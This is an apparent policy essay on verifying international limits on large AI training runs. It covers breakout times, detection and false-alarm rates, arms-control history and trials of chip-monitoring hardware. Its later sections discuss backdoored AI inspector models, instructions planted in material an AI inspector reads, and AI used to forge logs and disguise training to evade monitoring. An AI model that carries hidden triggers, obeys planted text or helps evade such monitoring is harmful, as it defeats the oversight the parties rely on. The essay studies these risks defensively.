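For a training run, breakout time depends mainly on how many chips the violator can use:

training time = computing required ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved)

The table assumes that each H100e is rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 35% of that speed. The largest runs so far have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use far more compute than most of today's models did.

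| Chips (H100e) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33 days | 330 days |
| 500,000 | 7 days | 66 days |
| 5 million | 16 hours | Under 7 days |

The last row is optimistic for the violator. Five million H100e is about a quarter of the world's supply of AI chips and would fill several sites as large as Colossus 2. Chips spread over several sites would probably achieve less than 35% of their rated speed. The violator would also need time for post-training before the model was very useful.

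However, if an agreement banned only large training runs, a state could legally do much of the preparation, such as collecting the data, writing the code and testing it in small experiments. Breakout time includes this preparation, but the other parties would have no violation to detect until the run began. They would then have to catch it within the time needed for training and any post-training.

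### Hidden breakout and open breakout

A state could train a banned model at a secret site or openly in its declared data centres. A secret project would have fewer chips and therefore take longer, which gives the other side more time to find it. Suppose a state trains a model of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 hidden H100e, which takes eleven months, and the other side has a 10% chance each month of discovering the project. If a response takes three months, the other side must discover the project in the first eight months to stop the run before it finishes, and it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of doing so. If a response takes six months, the chance falls to 41%. Governments could improve these odds considerably by agreeing in advance how to respond.

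In an open breakout, the state expels the inspectors or starts a banned training run while they watch. Detection could take only hours, but with millions of chips the run would finish within days or weeks. Sanctions would have had little effect by then. The other side could attack the data centres or start a similar run. If the other side had kept its chips and developers, the violator's lead might be only a week or two.

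Large declared stocks of chips therefore shorten the time needed to respond as well as the time needed to break out. They also help a country catch up with a hidden project. If the other side discovered the project in the example on day 300, it could match the computing done so far in about six days on 5 million H100e. Its model might still be worse, since the secret project might have better algorithms. The two countries would also be racing again, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

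A detection limit that looks strict for one data centre can be too loose for a whole country, because a state could take a little computing from each declared site, as in a protracted diversion. The best combination of power checks that Kimpson, Baker and Graham considered could still miss hidden work equal to 5.9% of a site's rated maximum. At a site of 100,000 H100e, that is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP every three months. This figure already counts operations actually performed, so the 35% in the table does not reduce it. One such site would need more than five years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Twenty would need a little over three months, if they could work together without anyone noticing the traffic between them.

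### Why AI has no agreed significant quantity

The IAEA can set a detection deadline for each material because it knows roughly how much is needed for a bomb. That figure comes from physics, and the 8 kg for plutonium is the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary. Nobody knows of an amount of computing at which a model becomes dangerous, and experts disagree about which abilities would count as dangerous. Any such amount would also fall every year as algorithms improved.

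Computing is also just one of several starting points. A state that had secretly kept the weights of a prohibited model could load them onto chips within hours. A state with a permitted model might add a dangerous skill by post-training, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about eight hours on 100,000 H100e. A state whose chips were still in boxes would first have to build a data centre, which reportedly took xAI 122 days in Memphis and Huawei about 20 months at Horinger. An AI version of the IAEA's table would need a row for each of these cases, and some of the times would be too short for any inspection schedule.

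For large training runs, though, the parties could choose a figure by convention. They would agree on an amount of computing to keep out of reach and on how long they needed to detect and respond, then calculate how many hidden chips would be too many:

significant number of chips = computing to deny ÷ (speed achieved per chip × time needed to detect and respond)

With 10²⁷ FLOP and one year to detect and respond, the parties could tolerate about 90,000 hidden H100e. If they could detect and respond within six months, they could tolerate twice as many. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the one-year figure would fall to about 3,400 after three years. The parties would have to revise it often and search for smaller sites each time.

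The IAEA's quantities are partly conventions too. The agency describes them as approximate and warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. But the parties to an AI agreement would know far less about what is possible below the threshold they chose.

### Combining uncertain evidence

Setting a figure for how much cheating matters does not settle how likely the verifier must be to catch it. Harack and colleagues conclude that every verification tool is imperfect, so verifiers will often have to combine several.

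The chance of detection rises quickly as a verifier adds independent sources, but sources often fail together, because one well-run security service can defeat several of them. Suppose a verifier has three sources, each of which catches half of all violations on average. If they were independent, the three together would catch 87.5%. But suppose half of the violators are skilled and half are careless, and each source catches 20% of the skilled ones and 80% of the careless ones. Each source still catches half on average, but the three together now catch only 74%. They catch nearly all of the careless violators but only 49% of the skilled ones.

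Adding three more sources of the same kind would raise the figure for skilled violators to 74%, compared with 98% if all six were independent. A verifier would gain more from a source that skilled and careless violators find equally hard to defeat. A power meter that both sides had built and guarded might be one.

Some connections between sources help the verifier. Inspectors can use a satellite image of an unexplained building to decide where to go, and interviewers can use a discrepancy in the records to decide what to ask about.

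### What would deter a cheat?

The verifier can work out the chance of detection it needs from the cheat's point of view. Suppose a state that gets away with cheating gains *G*, and one that the others catch loses *L*. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the state can expect on average

(1 − q) × G − q × L

This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

q > G ÷ (G + L)

The condition is a simpler version of Coe and Vaynman's, which also accounts for how fast the violator can arm. It shows how much punishment would be needed at each of the IAEA's three settings. If a state faced a single inspection, a 20% chance of detection would deter it only if it stood to lose more than four times what it could gain. A 50% chance would deter it if the loss exceeded the gain. A 90% chance, which Baker and colleagues mention as possibly enough for AI, would deter it if the gain was less than nine times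 the loss.

The condition assumes that the others catch the cheat before it has collected the gain. It also assumes that the state calculates carefully. A leader who overrates his security service will underestimate *q*, and one who fears humiliation may be deterred by a much lower *q*. Nobody can measure *G* or *L* for advanced AI, so the formula is mostly useful for showing why people who disagree about the gain also disagree about the inspections.

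### Why most alarms could be false

A verifier could catch more cheats by investigating weaker signs, but it would also accuse more honest states. This tradeoff matters most when cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of states cheat in a given year, and the checks catch 90% of them but also raise an alarm for 5% of honest states. In 1,000 yearly reviews, the checks would raise an alarm in 18 of the 20 cases of cheating and 49 of the 980 honest cases. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, would be correct.

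The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives 5% as the usual upper limit for false alarms in its accounting tests, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. With a 1% false alarm rate, about 65% of the alarms in the example would be correct. Chip-level classifiers like those Rahman and Tajdari tested raise false alarms far too often to support an accusation without further checks.

A second check with the same error rates would help. If the verifier accused a state only when both checks raised an alarm, 87% of its accusations would be correct, but it would catch only 81% of cheats. If it acted on either alarm, it would catch 99% of cheats, but only 17% of its accusations would be correct. These figures assume that the two checks err independently. An unusual but legal batch of inference might set off both a power meter and a workload classifier, and then the second alarm would add almost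 no evidence.

A first alarm should therefore lead to questions and a closer look. The IAEA, for example, can request a special inspection when a state's explanations do not satisfy it. But three weeks of questions and visits would take up almost a third of a 66-day training run and would last longer than the run on 5 million H100e.

Someone also has to decide what the evidence means. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this judgement as subjective and inseparable from the political mood. The SALT II treaty, for instance, let each side encrypt the data its missiles sent back during tests unless the encryption impeded verification, but did not make clear when it would. The Soviet Union began encrypting this data in the mid-1970s, and President Reagan included the practice in a list of alleged violations in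 January 1984. An AI agreement that let operators encrypt their network traffic "unless it impedes verification" would invite the same dispute.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American governments had to decide how much doubt they would accept long before the question arose for AI. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, thought many people asked only whether violations would be detected. His *After Detection* (Iklé, 1961) asked what would follow. A violator who expects the others to do nothing has little reason to fear discovery. If the others catch 90% of violations but act on only half of those, a violator faces a 45% chance of a response. Under the deterrence condition, that is too low to deter a state that would gain as much by getting away with cheating as it would lose if punished.

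In 1969, President Nixon told his negotiators that no agreement could be perfectly verifiable, and that they should ask whether the United States could identify, in time to respond, evasion large enough to pose a significant risk. He called this standard "adequate" verification. A Verification Panel studied what the government could check, and *Report to the Congress on U.S. Foreign Policy by President Nixon* credited it with resolving many policy differences.

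A declassified paper from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, points out a weakness in how officials applied the standard. They judged the measures in the 1972 and 1974 agreements adequate largely from their experience in the late 1960s with even older weapons. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily make the same mistake by designing checks for the training methods in use at the time, and AI changes much faster than missiles did.

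The Carter administration kept the standard. It accepted that some cheating might go undetected but argued that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the military balance, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). Critics thought this position too trusting. *SALT II*, a supporting statement prepared for the Senate debate, replied that the United States did not trust the Soviet Union and that verification was a substitute for trust.

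Reagan replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue*, a 1987 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called this a more stringent test, with an emphasis on on-site inspection. The SALT treaties had counted missile launchers, which satellites could see, because Moscow refused the inspections needed to count warheads. The INF Treaty did provide for inspectors. Yet Reagan's definition was close to Nixon's. A text in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* explains that "effective" verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The two administrations differed more in how much access they demanded and how much doubt they would accept.

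Neither word answered Iklé's question. In May 1986, more than two years after listing alleged Soviet violations, Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives Soviet violations as the primary reason. The decision also freed the Soviet Union from the limits, so it is hard to see it as much of a punishment.

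### Which standard fits AI?

Some people think that AI needs something much closer to certainty than either standard. They argue that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI could gain a lead that no rival could reverse, perhaps because the AI would speed up further research, so missing one violation would be enough to lose everything. In the deterrence condition, a gain 99 times as large as the loss requires a 99% chance of being caught. Seven independent sources that each caught half of all violations would just reach that level, but real sources are not fully independent. If the winner also became strong enough to ignore any punishment, *L* would shrink towards zero and only certain detection would deter it.

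The other view, which Nixon and Carter held, is that small violations are tolerable. According to the preface to the SIPRI book, total certainty is unobtainable, and the question is what scale of evasion would matter militarily. For AI, supporters of this view can point to the covert project described by the AI Futures Project. That project has 1/400 of the world's computing, and the group expects it to advance slowly. Rivals who discovered it late could still use their much larger stocks of chips to catch up. A standard that ignores small violations would also require fewer intrusive inspections and lead to fewer false accusations, which might decide whether states sign at all.

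The disagreement is mainly about how much advantage a small amount of computing can give, and how quickly. For a cap on very large pre-training runs, current evidence supports tolerating some undetected cheating. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would need about nine years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so missing it would matter little as long as the threshold stayed there. The case for near-certain detection is stronger for post-training and for stolen or hidden weights, where a few chips might be enough. It also becomes stronger for pre-training each year that algorithms improve.

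Even certain detection would not solve the problem of open breakout. If a state with 5 million H100e started a prohibited run in front of inspectors, the others would know the same day but would still have less than a week to respond. If such a run could give a decisive lead, the number of chips each side could switch to training at short notice matters more than the inspectors' accuracy.

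## Will verification get easier or harder, and can AI do it?

Over the next decade, checking declared computing will probably get easier, because researchers are building and testing devices for the job. Ruling out undeclared computing will probably get harder, because each year states have more chips they could switch to prohibited work, verifiers have more chips to account for, and violators need fewer chips. AI systems may help with both, though they are better suited to reading evidence than to finding sites that leave little of it.

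### More chips, from more places

If the parties register every new chip from the day an agreement starts, the hidden stock cannot grow, and verifiers only have to find what was hidden at the beginning. This follows from the way *How to Catch a GPU* divides the problem. Delay therefore makes verification harder, because more chips can be hidden before registration begins. Of the 20.2 million H100e in Epoch AI's count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the rest, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.4 million.

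The AI Futures Project hopes verifiers will eventually find 98.5% of all chips. At that rate, they would miss about 300,000 H100e of today's stock, and 3 million of the roughly 200 million H100e that exist at the start of 2029 in the group's scenario. If a state could gather those 3 million and run them together, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 11 days, compared with about three and a half months for the 300,000.

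Many chips already in use also lack the security features that attestation needs. They will become a smaller share of the total, but their number matters more. Today's stock would be a tenth of 200 million H100e, yet it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under two days. Devices attached from outside might cover older chips, though it is unclear whether they would work in every case. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another approach at a May 2026 workshop, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, which co-hosted the event. Operators would prove what their machines were doing through memory tests like Amodo Design's wipes, which might spare them from refitting their data centres.

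Verifiers also benefit because few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML), one dominant foundry (TSMC) and three producers of high-bandwidth memory. CXMT's new memory line in China has made that list slightly out of date, and UBS expects Chinese companies to supply most of China's AI processors by 2028.

This trend makes it harder for the US to monitor China without China's consent. It would do less harm to a treaty, which could place inspectors at Chinese factories too. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today, and even a smaller one would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

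### Smaller sites matter more

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Telling an AI data centre from an ordinary one is harder than recognising a data centre, so the practical limit for finding AI data centres could be higher.

Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, failing to find a site of 10,000 H100e would matter little today. But if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, after two years that site could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in a year. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, it could do so after one year of progress, and after two years the run would take about a month. *How to Catch a GPU* calls the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and concludes that the search for hidden capacity would reach it before monitoring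 of known chips. Monitoring would get more expensive but would not fail in the same way, because inspectors can check each known chip however small the prohibited run is.

Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a site that stays just under 10 megawatts can hold more H100e with each generation.

### Larger sites and more secure chips

Companies are concentrating computing in giant sites like Colossus 2, which is more than ten times as large as the biggest site of September 2024. Verifiers could more easily install and guard equipment at a few dozen such sites than at thousands of small ones, but this trend does little to help them detect a government that deliberately builds small sites.

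New chips could also carry better security. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits spread across a chip each count the chip's work against a licence and stop the chip when the licence runs out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The quickest alternative would use the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia built those to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software can access them.

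Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the leading chip firms had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the features into every maker's chips.

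### What the trials have shown so far

Amodo Design has announced its pilot of network taps and DiFR but has not published results from the complete system. Some components do have results. For example, Kimpson tested his hidden-training detector on an H200, using current sensors that Amodo supplied, and Amodo has published timings for its memory wipes.

Lucid Computing has published a more detailed plan, in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company is fitting equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, inside a government-funded research institute that runs its own work on them. The equipment is meant to support three claims:

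- **Where the chips are.** An added control board starts before the server does, checks the server's built-in software and ties it to an identity that auditors can match to a place.
- **What the chips are doing.** A separate computer compares power readings and network measurements with a signed list of jobs.
- **Which model is loaded.** The processors attest to the software and weights.

A cheat would have to make all the signals agree, so a false power reading might be exposed by the network measurements.

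The institute's security team will try to defeat the system, for example by swapping the memory chips that hold the server's software, forging attestations, falsifying power readings or tampering with the hardware. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and both sides agree beforehand how to publish the results, including failures. This arrangement may be more valuable than any of the devices, because a company testing its own product has little reason to look for the attacks that would embarrass it most.

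Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. At a site of 100,000 H100e, an error of 10% could conceal about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, nearly three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Lucid also aims to detect any unauthorised movement of the chips and to repair every serious flaw that the testers find.

The project will take 18 months. Lucid describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It would cover 16 chips, and nobody knows how to install and check devices like these on 100,000 chips. It would not cover undeclared chips.

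Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* also reports Amodo's assessment of the field. Amodo found significant progress on methods for checking a computation by repeating it, but rated three other areas "not on track": the security of the servers that would repeat the computation, checks that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Work on attacking the complete method had not started. Lucid hopes to change some of these ratings, and offers researchers free space in a Californian data centre if they commit to publishing their findings.

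### What the Institute for Progress recommends

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Institute for Progress, August 2026). The May workshop drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, but it covered several neighbouring fields, such as cryptography and hardware security.

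The report argues that without better tools, governments that wanted an agreement today would need large-scale inspections or would have to shut down data centres. With better tools, they could restrict the most dangerous work and let the rest continue. Six of its 23 recommendations concern verification:

1. CAISI, the US testing centre, should lead a consortium with industry to decide what needs verifying and by when.
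2. The consortium should provide shared test hardware. A single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.
3. It should offer prizes, including a contest in which teams try to cheat on one another.
4. It should build a pilot data centre in which every part of the system works together.
5. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should fund prototypes, and the National Science Foundation should fund the underlying science.
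6. Intelligence agencies should get better at locating foreign computing without the other side's help.

In the contest, each team would get a cluster of less than a megawatt, enough for about 1,200 H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency. The teams would sign mock agreements with each other while running real AI workloads, and win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. This would give researchers a record, which they badly lack, of how often verification fails when capable people have a strong reason to defeat it. The contest would be more informative if a government's own hackers took part, and the report recommends that intelligence agencies attack the pilot data centre.

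The sixth recommendation is a hedge, because Fist and colleagues expect that governments might want a deal before the other tools are ready and would then have to rely mostly on intelligence.

### Will the tools arrive in time?

| Measure | Lead time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and large-scale inspections | Available now | Fist and colleagues |
| Devices attached to existing chips | Perhaps several months of focused effort | Harack and colleagues |
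| A tested pilot on 16 chips | 18 months | Lucid Computing |
| Verified rules on computing in data centres | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| New security features across most chips | Five and a half to eight years | Ansari |

The Lucid plan suggests "several months" is optimistic for anything a rival would trust. Harack and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how hard or expensive it would be to fit network devices at scale. Their estimate of a "few years" counts from when governments make a serious effort, and the field's small size, about 50 people, suggests this hasn't happened.

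Several forecasts of AI progress have timelines shorter than these lead times. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher expects AI to do a substantially larger share of research within the next several years, and much or perhaps all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project is already evading an agreement at the start of 2029. New chip features would arrive years after that date. External devices might be ready by then, but only if work on a much larger scale began almost immediately.

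Fist and colleagues also estimate that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks doubles about every five months. If that continued through Lucid's 18-month project, attackers' AI would be about 12 times as capable, by that measure, at the end as at the start. A device that passes the tests might need retesting soon afterwards.

These forecasts are very uncertain, and slower AI development would give verifiers more time. But verification research is cheap compared with the data centres it would help monitor, so governments can fund it before knowing whether the forecasts are right.

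### AI as a reader of pictures and logs

The classifiers that look for signs of AI training in power readings are already small AI systems. Similar software could search satellite images for cooling equipment. Suppose a country has 500,000 buildings big enough for a 10-megawatt site, and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000. Analysts would have 500 false alarms to rule out, which a large intelligence service could manage. If sites with only a few racks mattered, perhaps 5 million buildings would be big enough. The software would then wrongly flag 5,000 of them, and the real site might look ordinary from above.

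AI could also help verifiers by reading public documents. The IAEA collects and analyses published scientific literature to help check what states tell it about their nuclear work, and Scher thinks verifiers could do the same with AI research. A language model could go through papers, job advertisements and procurement notices in many languages, and look for researchers who have suddenly stopped publishing. This would mainly catch people who aren't trying hard to hide.

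AI would be more useful inside a declared laboratory, where inspectors would have much more to read. If a company had 10,000 AI agents doing research, each writing 20 tokens a second, they would write about 17 billion tokens a day. At 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day, a person could read 144,000 tokens, so inspectors would need about 120,000 people to read everything. At the speeds Scher and Thiergart quote for Llama 3.1 405B, 40 copies of the model could do it on 640 chips.

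Scher suggests having an AI system screen all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as a new training algorithm, and human inspectors would never see the rest. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in their code, so this would change only what the AI looks for. Monitoring AI agents this way raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading employees' messages.

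Someone still has to make sure that the reviewing software checks everything. A laboratory could keep some code off the system or run a weaker version of the software. Scher and Thiergart had a similar concern about filters that check what a model is used for, since it may be difficult to verify that an operator who wants to cheat is running them properly. Network fingerprints like those Cankaya and colleagues propose could help show that the logs match what passed through the cables, but they would not cover work on a separate, undeclared machine.

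Even very accurate software would produce some false alarms. If documents averaged 2,000 tokens and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, inspectors would have to examine about 86 innocent documents every day, and the laboratory would have to show them each one.

### An inspector that forgets

Fist and colleagues describe an AI inspector that would reduce this exposure. A trusted model would examine secret material, give the shortest answer needed, such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped. It could work in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Both sides would confirm which model would do the inspection, load it onto a freshly wiped machine, and let it answer questions agreed in advance.

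An AI model could judge what an experiment was for, unlike an instrument that compares an object with a reference. Without the model, human inspectors would have to read the code to make that judgment. Whether rivals would accept the model's judgment depends on how much they trust four things.

Each side would worry that the other had trained the model in its own favour. A hidden trigger, like those Hubinger and colleagues trained into their models, might escape the other side's tests. The parties could train a model together and keep a transcript, but this would be slow and expensive. Or each could supply its own model, and inspectors could look more closely whenever either model reported a violation. A rigged model could not hide its own side's violation, because the rival's model would read the same material. But it could falsely report a violation by an honest laboratory whenever it came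 across something its makers wanted human inspectors to see.

The hardware has to run exactly that model and keep nothing afterwards. The security features in current chips offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, and usually cannot handle the largest models at a practical scale. The inspector might therefore have to be less capable than the models whose development it was checking. Wiping the hardware is also difficult. If Amodo Design's method left even a gigabyte untouched, that space could hold more than 150 million words, and a valuable training technique may take only a page.

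The inspected state also writes much of what the AI inspector reads, and could plant instructions in it, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek's models. Publishing the inspector's weights would help both sides check it, but would also let a cheating state test planted texts on it in private. If one planted text in 1,000 fools the model, a state that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find one that works. The parties could instead pick the inspector at random from a pool after the state had committed to its material. That would help only if a text that fooled one model usually failed against the others, but models with similar training often share weaknesses.

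Finally, the parties need to know how often the inspector is wrong. They could plant violations and see whether it finds them. An inspector that misses 5% of violations would catch all of 59 planted ones less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. That evidence would apply only to violations like the planted ones, and a government would try to invent a different kind. Repeating the inspection with the same model would not help much, because it would probably make the same mistake again.

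Nobody appears to have published a trial of such an inspector between parties that wanted to deceive each other. The Institute for Progress lists it among immature technologies, and the May workshop treated confidential analysis by AI as a question for future research. The idea is worth testing in a contest like the one the Institute proposes, where one team could write the material and another could choose the model. For now, such an inspector is better suited to deciding where human inspectors should look than to clearing a country of suspicion.

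### AI on the side that hides

A cheating state could use the same tools. It could have AI write years of plausible logs for work that never happened, or rewrite prohibited code to resemble permitted code. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds of disguising training. AI agents with some spare chips could go through hundreds, and the state would need only the disguise that worked best. Agents could also search for flaws in the taps, sensors and trusted servers.

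Verifiers could search for those flaws first. At the May workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program or chip design does what its specification requires. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, both sides could check a simple device much more thoroughly than testers can now. The proof would cover only the design, so it would not show whether someone had altered the device during manufacture or installation.

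The parties would also have to agree on every repair to the verification system. A cheater who found a flaw could exploit it the same day, but the verifier would have to explain the flaw, get the other side to approve a new version and install it at every site. An agreement could shorten this delay by setting a deadline for repairs, and could let inspectors watch a site more closely until the repair is in place.

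AI helps the verifier least against small secret projects, which could replace most of their staff with AI researchers. Scher notes that AI researchers are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human ones, especially if a smaller model can run on consumer hardware.

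## Should an agreement prohibit only what can be verified?

States could leave out of an agreement whatever inspectors cannot check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963. Early that year they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

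The United States and the Soviet Union could each check compliance with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty from outside the other's territory, and the treaty ended most radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. But testing continued underground, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### The case for leaving unverifiable rules out

When states sign an unverified ban, honest ones stop the work while cheaters continue in secret. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that holding back makes sense for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival is held back too.

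How much confidence it needs depends on what it could lose. Suppose a state gains 2 if both sides keep a ban, loses 6 if it complies while its rival secretly cheats, and gets 0 if both keep racing. If *c* is the chance that the rival cheats, the state can expect

2 × (1 − c) − 6 × c

This is positive only if *c* is below 25%. Now suppose inspectors catch two-thirds of cheats early enough for the state to resume the race without loss. The average loss from a cheating rival falls from 6 to 2, and the state should sign if *c* is below 50%. Inspections would therefore let it make an agreement with a rival it trusts much less.

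Suspicion can also do damage when nobody is cheating. War on the Rocks points out that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, which requires more intrusive checks and exposes more secrets.

When the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States attaches conditions to a foreign investment that raises security concerns, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author worked on agreements containing such conditions, applies the same test to the voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026. In the accord, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A company could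 adopt none of them without breaking the accord, so there is no compliance to verify.

Some Chinese researchers also want claims that others can check. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong says others besides developers could hold these records too.

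### What happened to earlier agreements

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. By 1975 the United States had put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 silos whose earlier missiles had carried one. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union also fitted its missiles with multiple warheads. Both sides could verify the limit on launchers, but the competition it was meant to slow continued in warheads.

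The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could verify compliance. Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the limit from 1976.

Seismologists estimated the size of each test from its shock waves. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada could make a Soviet test look two or three times as large as it was. In 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The treaty required both sides to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped to settle the matter, but only after they ratified it. In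 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site, and in 1990 they agreed on a protocol with on-site measurements. The treaty took effect that December, about seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

This history is evidence against the view that suspicion destroys an unverified agreement. By the late 1980s many American seismologists had concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, so the limit seems to have held for 14 years without being in force. However, neither side had much to gain from a slightly larger test, whereas a state that secretly exceeded a training cap might gain much more.

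The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Moscow had earlier wanted to keep some of them, but a complete ban was easier to check. Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and a state secretly has 120. Finding one missile tells inspectors almost nothing, because it may be legal, so they have to account for at least 101 to prove a violation. If the treaty allows none, one photograph of a missile is enough. If each of 20 hidden missiles has an independent 5% chance of being seen, the other side has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one.

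Even a total ban has to cover something inspectors can recognise. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile at the centre of the final INF dispute and said its range was just under 500 kilometres, which nobody could check by looking at the missile.

For AI, a total ban on large training runs would be easier to verify than a quota of, say, five a year. Under a quota, inspectors who detected a large run would still have to show that it was not one of the five. But a ban on "dangerous" models would have the same weakness as the range limit, because nobody can tell by looking at a data centre whether a model is dangerous.

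Verification does not guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and allowed inspections, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up among the main obstacles to extending it.

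### When an unverified rule is still useful

The strongest evidence against unverified bans is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated by running a secret weapons program called Biopreparat. But the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed and without a matching Soviet promise. American officials doubted that the weapons had much military value for a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want poorer countries to follow the American example by developing them. The convention matched existing American policy, so the United States had little reason to cheat.

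A rule can work without inspectors if a state would keep it even after learning that its rival had broken it. A government that prohibits its own AI from launching nuclear weapons would probably keep that rule whatever its rival did, because an accidental launch would be a disaster for the country that launched. It would probably not keep a cap on training if the rival had just trained a much better model, so a cap probably needs verification. Rules that work without inspectors may change little, though, since states would have followed them anyway.

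A ban can also influence people inside a state. Scientists may refuse to work on something illegal, companies may decline to fund it, and an employee who learns of it has a definite violation to report. When Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat, he gave Western governments evidence that Moscow was violating a treaty, and they used it to press for visits. Employees of the companies in the White House accord have no comparable violation to report, because the accord requires so little of those companies.

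Whistleblowers can help verify compliance with rules that instruments cannot check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists legal protection for whistleblowers as a verification mechanism, alongside audit trails and chip attestation. Whistleblowing is much more useful for verifying a ban on work inside large companies than a ban on small secret projects.

### Rules about what is visible

Agreements often restrict a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the parties care about. SALT used launchers as a proxy for destructive power. Most AI proposals use chips or FLOP as a proxy for dangerous abilities.

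A computing limit can prohibit harmless work and allow dangerous work. A speech translation model might need a very large training run, while a specialised biology model could be dangerous after a much smaller one. Developers will also change their methods to fit the rule, as missile designers did under SALT. If states capped pre-training, developers would put more effort into post-training and better algorithms, which are harder to verify. The rule could make the next agreement more difficult, even if nobody broke it.

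The SALT II negotiators improved their proxies in two ways. First, the treaty counted every missile of a type that either side had tested with multiple warheads as having them, whatever it actually carried. Each side could watch the other's flight tests, so neither had to look inside the missiles. An AI agreement could likewise count every well-connected cluster as a training cluster unless its owner could show otherwise. Second, the treaty required visible differences between certain bombers that could carry long-range cruise missiles and those that could not. The slow links between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart describe would similarly create a physical difference between sites that can train large models and sites that can only run them.

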